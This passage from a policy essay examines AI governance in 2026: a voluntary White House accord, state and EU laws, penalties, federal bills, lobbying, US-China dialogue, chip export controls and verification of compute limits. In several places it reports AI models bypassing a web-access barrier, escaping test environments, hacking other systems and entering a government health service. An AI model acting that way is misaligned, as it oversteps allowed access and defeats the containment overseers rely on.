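4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

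The accord set no deadline or penalty, and it gave nobody outside the companies the power to stop a release. Trump called it "morally binding".

The administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, as the vice president said the day the accord was unveiled (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). This approach is faster than passing a law. The accord also brought in companies with weaker safety records, such as Elon Musk's, which had released Grok 4 without the usual safety report. A director who has received an auditor's written warning can't easily claim later, in court or to investors, that nobody told the board.

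But the accord adds little to what the leading companies were already doing. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that they had several of the practices in place, and that these don't always work. An OpenAI model had already bypassed an internal barrier meant to keep it off the web. The companies choose their own auditors, and an independent committee is weak if its members can easily be removed. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace directors who disagree with him.

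The government could still punish a company informally, for example by withholding contracts. But it has used that power against Anthropic for refusing to loosen its limits on military use, so the threat doesn't reliably make companies more cautious. The Federal Trade Commission can also sue companies that mislead consumers, and has done so over broken privacy promises. To do the same here, it would have to show that a company broke its promise, and "robust internal controls" is too vague for that.

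#### What has happened since

A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first official meeting on 15 October 2026. It has 120 days from then, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force is building a system for companies to report incidents, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

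On 3 December the six companies accepted dates. Each is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aims to have its board committee meet. The dates make the accord more specific, but it is still voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The parties also have not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

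Anthropic and OpenAI had already brought in outside evaluators by November, so they need to do little more to meet the deadline for auditors. The other four companies will be a better test of whether the accord changes anything. A company could meet every deadline even if its auditor hasn't seen anything yet and its committee has met only once.

### How a law turns a promise into a duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, builds on the safety frameworks that companies had adopted voluntarily. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. If a company commits in its framework to testing every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, then releases one without the test, the state's attorney general can take it to court, whereas before 2026 the company risked bad publicity.

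The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which helps because outsiders can't see for themselves whether a company keeps its word. But the company still decides what its framework promises, so if it writes a vague one, its legal duty will be vague too.

| Law | Who is covered | What they must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report serious incidents within 15 days | The state's emergency office receives incident reports; the attorney general enforces |
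| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Register, publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general enforces |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | Outside auditors as well as the state |
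| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU; the strictest duties apply to the most capable models | Document the model; for the most capable, also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft | The European Commission |

The New York law was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

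Illinois, unlike the other two states, requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits, and the law firm Morrison Foerster calls its law the first state law to do so. The value of these audits will depend on whether auditors examine the actual risks or only a company's procedures, as auditors in the chemical industry seem to have done.

#### Europe's stronger powers

The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model if the company doesn't. Companies can show that they comply with the law by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses must still comply with the law and show in some other way that it does.

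Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, because their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such testing because the law exempts research. If they are right, the strongest law in force doesn't cover the stage at which some of the most worrying incidents have happened. A company could also use a dangerous model for its own research for months before offering it to anyone in Europe.

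Thresholds based on computing power create another gap. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a model could be dangerous without crossing a threshold that lawmakers set years earlier. Europe's law deals with this better than California's, because the Commission can also designate a model as high-risk based on its abilities.

### Are the penalties large enough?

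California's $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue, and New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation equals about 23 minutes. Europe's maximum fine for breaking its rules on general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue is about $2 billion.

The European cap on fines is based on revenue from the previous financial year, so it is lower for a company growing this fast. If Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter of 2026 only matches the third, its revenue for the year will be roughly $50 billion, and the largest fine in 2027 would be about $1.5 billion.

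Whether these sums deter a company depends on what it gains by breaking the rules, as in the earlier game with a fine. Suppose that skipping a safety test lets Anthropic release a model a month early, and that this raises its revenue that month by a tenth, an increase of about $570 million. A certain fine of $1 million would make no difference. With a fine of $1.5 billion, the expected cost of skipping the test would exceed the gain if the company put its chance of having to pay above 38%. That threshold would be lower if the company counted only its profit on the extra sales, but the Commission often takes years to decide a case and seldom imposes the maximum.

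#### What else deters a company

Losing a market can cost a company much more than a fine. If a fifth of Anthropic's revenue came from Europe, a year's ban on selling its models there would cost it almost $14 billion at its current rate of revenue, about nine times the largest fine. European businesses that rely on the models would also object to a ban, which makes the threat less believable.

American companies also face lawsuits from people they harm. Liability is partly well suited to AI, because a court can respond to a failure that no legislator foresaw. But it works badly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $1.4 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, its victims could recover at most 28% of their losses. A plaintiff must also show that the company's carelessness caused the harm, which may be impossible if an attacker did the damage and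 many models could have helped.

Insurance could make liability more effective if insurers charged careless AI companies more, as they do careless nuclear operators. But insurers need a record of past losses to set a price, and there is none for AI catastrophes. Bad publicity costs nothing to create and quickly reaches customers and recruits, but no company has yet lost much business by weakening a safety promise. Shareholders of a listed company can also sue if it misleads them about its safety practices and the share price falls when the truth comes out.

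California's small fine may therefore matter less than the information its law produces. An incident report can lead to a lawsuit, a newspaper story or a European investigation, any of which could cost a company more than $1 million. Companies that are unlikely to face those consequences have much less reason to obey.

### What a federal law might require

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei argued that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five principles he proposed for legislation:

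1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and it discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a release, and also training or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to take them in.
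4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** One option is a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors.
5. **Pacing.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The second principle would fill the largest gap in the White House accord and cover the internal use that Europe's research exemption may leave out. Giving officials this power has risks, particularly when an administration is in a dispute with one of the companies. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, and a company would presumably also need a quick way to appeal.

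Anthropic already observes its own 14-day waiting period. If a company trained a new model every 120 days and the wait added all 14 days to each cycle, progress would slow by about 10%. In practice it would slow less, because researchers can keep working with the older model. A two-week wait is more useful for testing than for slowing development. The fifth principle could slow development much more, but it is the least specific, because Amodei named no rate and the companies don't agree on how to measure one.

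Complying with most of the first three principles would cost Anthropic little, as it already assesses its models and has evaluators in its offices. Rivals with fewer safeguards would have to spend more to catch up. The fourth and fifth principles would restrain Anthropic itself. Once legislators write numbers into a bill, its support for those two will be better evidence of its sincerity.

#### Rival proposals

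The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies. In exchange, it would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

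A draft Senate bill that emerged in September would go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

OpenAI's blueprint relies more on a stronger federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would evaluate frontier models and measure how far AI is improving itself. A commentary published by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the blueprint reads as a list of obligations, although some steps must come before others. For instance, officials can't compare companies' safety tests until somebody has developed tests that give comparable results. Amodei's principles have the same problem, which a law could address by phasing in the duties as the tests improve.

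### Can Washington override the states?

Congress can replace state laws with a federal one, which lawyers call preemption. Companies reasonably dislike having to follow fifty sets of rules. The danger is that Congress will replace the state rules with weaker ones, or with none.

In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal safety rules in return. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republican lawmakers tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage states from passing new ones.

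Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models also lets companies decide whether to give security agencies early access to their models, and the agencies have no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

Amodei now wants a federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, which states could exceed. He also opposes exempting companies from liability just because they comply with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points and would let a federal law preempt state laws only on the specific matters it covers. Companies would like more uniformity than minimum requirements give them. But the three state laws are similar enough that a company can meet most of their requirements with one framework, so the usual complaint about a patchwork of state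 laws is weaker here than in other areas of AI law.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that Trump's administration would veto whatever they passed. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so a strong law would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may cooperate because they have seen the consequences of inaction. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard is possible. So for at least the next year, the states and Europe will probably remain the main sources of binding rules.

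### Who is paying to shape the rules?

Most of the known political money has come from people who want lighter rules or a single national standard. Leading the Future, a political committee launched in August 2025, said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta had put $65 million into its own committees for state elections by February 2026, according to *The New York Times*.

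On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These figures come from early in the campaign and leave out ordinary lobbying. They are also small for this industry. Anthropic now earns $125 million in about 16 hours. If a committee of that size could delay a strict law by even a week, the delay would be worth more to the companies it spared than the committee cost.

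Companies also shape bills more directly. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic had asked for changes that weakened the bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025. Amodei describes this record as a pragmatic attempt to get the strictest rules that could pass, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

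A leak in October 2026 made that account harder to accept. Anthropic had said in its June *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress shouldn't override state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own proposal, and that any preemption should be "surgical". Yet the draft bill it then circulated to a few congressional offices would have overridden state laws much more broadly. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, saw that omission as the problem, because a draft bill shows legislators what its sponsor will settle for.

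On 7 December Amodei admitted that the preemption clause was too broad and that Anthropic shouldn't have presented the document as if it were a complete bill. He promised that the company would support all five of his principles. The promise is fairly easy to check, since legislators and journalists will see which bills the company backs and which amendments it asks for.

### Is this regulatory capture?

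Costly rules can help the large companies they restrict by burdening smaller competitors more. Suppose that complying with a safety law costs $10 million a year whatever a company's size. That is about 0.015% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, but 10% for a start-up with revenue of $100 million, perhaps enough to put it out of business. A large company might therefore welcome the law even if it did nothing for safety.

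In a related industry, the market for website technology became 17% more concentrated soon after Europe's privacy law took effect in 2018, according to *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023). Websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for their European visitors, and they tended to keep the biggest ones.

Lawmakers can prevent much of this by exempting small developers. Under the $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York, the start-up in the example would be exempt from the main duties. A company that had just crossed the threshold would pay 2% of its revenue, which is a heavier burden than Anthropic's but a bearable one. However, the exemption would also cover a well-funded start-up that trains a frontier model before it has a product or any revenue, and that model could be as dangerous as a large company's. A threshold based on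 a model's abilities would close that gap, as long as the government paid for the tests that small companies couldn't afford.

Critics also suspect that warnings about AI are a business strategy. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes sceptics who think such statements draw regulators' attention to the frontier while Anthropic keeps racing towards it. But most of the leading companies fought SB 1047, which they should have welcomed if they mainly wanted expensive rules to hurt small rivals. Companies didn't rush to support Amodei's principles either, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

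The lobbying record better fits a different kind of capture, in which companies accept a mild law because it blocks a stricter one. A weak federal standard that replaces state laws would have this effect, as would a rule that protects companies from lawsuits if they comply with the law. Exempting small developers does not prevent this. The remedy is to let states pass stricter laws and to leave liability rules unchanged. Amodei now says he supports both, but his company's own draft did not let states pass stricter laws.

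## How far have governments cooperated on AI?

A national law applies only within a country's borders, so it doesn't protect a careful company from less careful rivals abroad. Since 2023 governments have held four large summits on AI, linked their testing institutes and set up a scientific panel at the United Nations. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to keep talking about AI and to warn each other of incidents. Outside the European Union, no governments have yet agreed with each other to limit what their companies build.

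### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it imposed no obligations. The Bletchley summit also led to an international scientific report on AI risks, chaired by Yoshua Bengio.

| Summit | Who signed the main text | Who declined | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No major AI power | Catastrophic risks |
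| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | China | Safety, innovation and access |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | United States and Britain | Investment and access |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | No major AI power | Development and investment |

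Governments came closest to agreeing on a limit at the Seoul summit. While companies promised to publish safety frameworks, ministers said they would work together to define the point at which a model's risks become too severe. They hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained no such thresholds, and neither the United States nor Britain signed it. Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Britain objected that the statement had too little on national security and on how global governance would work in practice.

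The United States did sign the New Delhi declaration, which was voluntary and very general. The head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said at the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". This fits Barrett's point that a treaty can attract nearly every country if it requires very little of them.

Hosting a summit had also become a way to attract data centres. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI around the time of the Paris summit. Two weeks before its own summit, India offered a tax holiday until 2047 to foreign cloud companies that served customers worldwide from Indian data centres. It then counted more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges. A government that wants this money has a reason not to demand much of the companies, because they can build elsewhere.

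### The institutes and the United Nations

The summits' most practical product is a network of government institutes that test AI models. Its ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, first met in November 2024. They have run the same tests on the same models to find out why their results can differ, for example when they test in different languages. Any agreement on dangerous abilities would need this sort of work, because countries can't enforce a threshold that each measures differently.

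The network, which does not include China, still exists, but it and its British and American members have dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

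The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly global dialogue on AI in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 experts the following February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can summarise evidence but can't recommend policies, and military AI is outside its remit. The UN scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

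China wants the UN to play the central role in governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Trump opposes global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Because the two leading countries disagree so much about global bodies, their direct talks matter more.

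### What the United States and China agreed

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed until September 2026, when officials discussed AI during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including AI in trade consultations means senior officials discuss it regularly, but it also lets either side trade AI safety for concessions on other issues, such as tariffs and soybeans.

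Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards the two governments published nearly identical accounts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text has the same two items but calls the technology AI, even though the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term SI, according to The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and Beijing expected it "in November 2026".

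Neither text sets any limits. Before the visit, Trump had said that both he and China wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

#### What the incident channel could do

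A warning channel could still prevent a disaster. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, the Chinese government might mistake it for an attack by the American government. A quick message from the American government, with technical details that Chinese experts could check, might prevent retaliation.

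The channel can't do this reliably yet. Neither government has said who will staff it, which incidents are serious enough to report or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Washington also may not know about some incidents, because it is still building its own system for companies to report them. Even then, a company may hesitate to report a failure if the news will go to Beijing and from there to its Chinese competitors.

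Commercial incentives are otherwise fairly favourable, as they are for warnings between companies. But on the four tests, the promise is vague, outsiders can't check it, and a government that stayed silent would face no set penalty.

#### What happened in November

The United States and China seem to have wanted different things from the November talks. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, set out a more demanding agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It called for a shared definition of "major risk" and for rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. It also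 wanted more countries to have a say.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The first promise covers more than the second, since a drone that chooses its own target makes a military decision, but few generals would call one drone strike a major action.

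Neither the US nor China has explained how their understanding on military AI will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called more generally for both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a wider deal on "minimum guardrails", but neither government seems to have published any.

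It is unclear whether officials held the separate AI dialogue that was due in November. The governments had still not announced a date two days before the leaders met, and no results had appeared by early December. If the hour in Shenzhen was the dialogue, it produced no public rules for the incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Can democracies slow down only by as much as they lead?

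Amodei's claim that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and both normally advance at the same speed. If the American companies drop to half speed and the Chinese companies don't, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after a year. The American companies will have made six months of progress in that year, which gives them six extra months for safety work. If they stop completely, the lead is gone after six months, and they again gain six months.

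The result changes if Chinese companies slow down too. Let L be the lead, s the new American speed and c the Chinese speed, both as fractions of the normal speed. The Americans gain

L × (1 − s) / (c − s)

months before they lose the lead. With c = 1, this is just L. But Chinese companies learn from American ones, by copying their published methods and by training on their models' answers. If halving the American pace cut the Chinese pace to 0.8, a lead of six months would be worth 6 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 10 months. If the Chinese slowed as much as the Americans did, the lead would never run out.

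#### How big is the lead?

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind. This comparison uses released models. American companies have much stronger unreleased ones, so their true lead may be longer, although Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. A thief who copied an American model's weights could eliminate most of the lead overnight.

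Amodei hopes for a slowdown of at least a year, and a seven-month lead over China would cover only a little over half of that. By his own argument, the United States can't get the time he wants without China's cooperation, unless Chinese companies depend heavily on American progress. Anthropic's six-week delay would have used up only about a fifth of a seven-month lead, even if every American company had joined in.

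The argument also assumes that losing the lead would be worse than the danger of hurrying. Amodei believes this because he fears what an authoritarian state would do with powerful AI. Someone who thinks nobody can yet control such a system would disagree, since a system that escapes control is about equally dangerous whichever country built it.

#### Would China slow down too?

Chinese officials increasingly describe the dangers of AI in the same terms as Western researchers. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's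 economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life.

These statements make it harder to claim that Beijing doesn't take the risk seriously. They don't show that it would give up progress, because writing an essay requires no sacrifice. A Chinese company delaying a strong model on safety grounds, or a law forcing it to, would be better evidence.

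Each government has also treated warnings about AI as a trick to help the other side. ChinaTechNews reports that Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Both governments have since softened their tone. But Bessent still says that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and American controls have done much to drive China's pursuit of its own chips.

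When the United States and China each cite the other as the reason for not stopping, they may be sincere or making a convenient excuse. Washington could help to find out by offering to hold American companies to a particular limit for as long as China held its companies to the same one. If Beijing refused even a limit on which it could check American compliance, the argument that the United States must keep going to protect its lead would be much stronger. As far as the public record shows, neither government has made such an offer.

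### How sales shape the diplomacy

The American lead in AI depends partly on chips that American companies want to sell to China. The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed just inside the limits, and in the year to January 2025 it still earned about $17 billion in China, or 13% of its revenue.

US policy on selling AI chips to China has since swung back and forth. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. That summer it allowed them again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25%. The government now takes a share of the revenue from sales it is also supposed to review for risks to national security.

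Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and that a ban would only help Chinese chip makers. The argument has some merit, but the chips also help Chinese AI companies catch up, and by Amodei's reasoning, each month they gain leaves one less for safety work. The commercial benefit may be disappearing anyway. Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for the H200, as China tries to build its own chips.

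On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. The new restrictions also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Renting had been an obvious way to avoid the old restrictions. The H200 remains the best chip China can buy with a licence.

Chip export controls both help and hinder cooperation. They lengthen America's lead over China, which gives American companies more time to slow down. But they also convince Beijing that Washington wants to hold China back, which makes a joint slowdown look like another way of doing so. Controls also reduce American leverage, because the United States can only threaten to withhold chips it would otherwise sell. The Chemical Weapons Convention won companies' support because members could keep trading with one another. An AI agreement could similarly offer chips to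 countries that accept inspections, but the stricter the controls that apply to everyone, the more Washington would have to concede to make that offer.

#### China's own controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, covering models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, October 2026). A company would need permission to install a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

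The exceptions closely match commercial interests. Chinese companies could keep selling access to their models and winning users with free ones, while the state kept control of what a competitor could copy. Still, a government that licenses model exports has to know which models its companies have and what those models can do, and it would need the same information to enforce an international limit.

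The United States and China are competing for partners. In November the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. Asked about it, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should form "closed and exclusive" circles (曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Countries that want American chips and data centres may be reluctant to support rules that Washington opposes.

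### What could each side check?

A mutual limit would be worth little unless each country could check that the other was complying. Checking is easiest for large physical objects and gets harder as the evidence gets smaller.

| What the agreement limits | How another country could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of advanced chips | Sales records, factory output, inspections | Smuggling, and chips made at home |
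| Large data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | The building doesn't show what its computers are doing |
| Large training runs | Inspectors, monitoring devices, records kept by the chips | Needs close access, and much of the technology is untested |
| Better algorithms | Informers and spies | Research may need few chips and leave little trace |
| Secret use of a finished model | Inspectors and informers | A model is a file that people can copy |

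Even counting chips is difficult. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. As China makes more of its own chips, American sales records will become a less reliable guide to how many it has.

Chips could help verify where and how they are used, for instance by reporting their location or recording their work. But both countries would have to trust whoever built them. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, after American legislators proposed compulsory location tracking. Nvidia denied there were any. Both countries would more readily accept equipment they had designed and inspected together.

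In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to oversee AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to the chips, and three on people, including whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. They think governments could eventually use these methods to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but much of the equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a determined attacker.

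Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from ordinary use. That was fairly easy when most training was pretraining. It is harder with reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. An American company would also worry that a Chinese inspector who saw enough to tell the difference would learn how to build the model.

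#### Better algorithms need no extra chips

A limit on computing power becomes less effective as researchers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. At about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a run of that size takes 30,000 chips a little over three months. The chips draw roughly 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide. After two years of sixfold gains, a company could train an equally capable model with one thirty-sixth of the computing. That would take about 830 chips the same three months, and they would fit in an ordinary data centre that draws little more than one megawatt.

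Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in models' abilities. By his account, Anthropic trained most of the models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number. An inspector who looked only for the largest training runs would have missed these models.

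Limiting experiments wouldn't stop this progress either. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett examined 36 improvements used in two leading models, one American and one Chinese. Researchers could have developed about half of them even if they had been limited to eight advanced chips.

The sixfold figure may exaggerate how quickly small, hidden projects would catch up. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the largest gains in efficiency depend on scale, so developers with little computing power benefit much less. Large data centres also remain the only practical way to serve millions of customers, and a company cannot earn money from those customers with a secret model. This weakens a company's motive to cheat, but not an army's or an intelligence service's.

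An agreement to limit computing power could work for a few years if governments lowered the limit as algorithms improved. Each time they lowered it, inspectors would have to cover more and smaller data centres, including many that have nothing to do with frontier AI.
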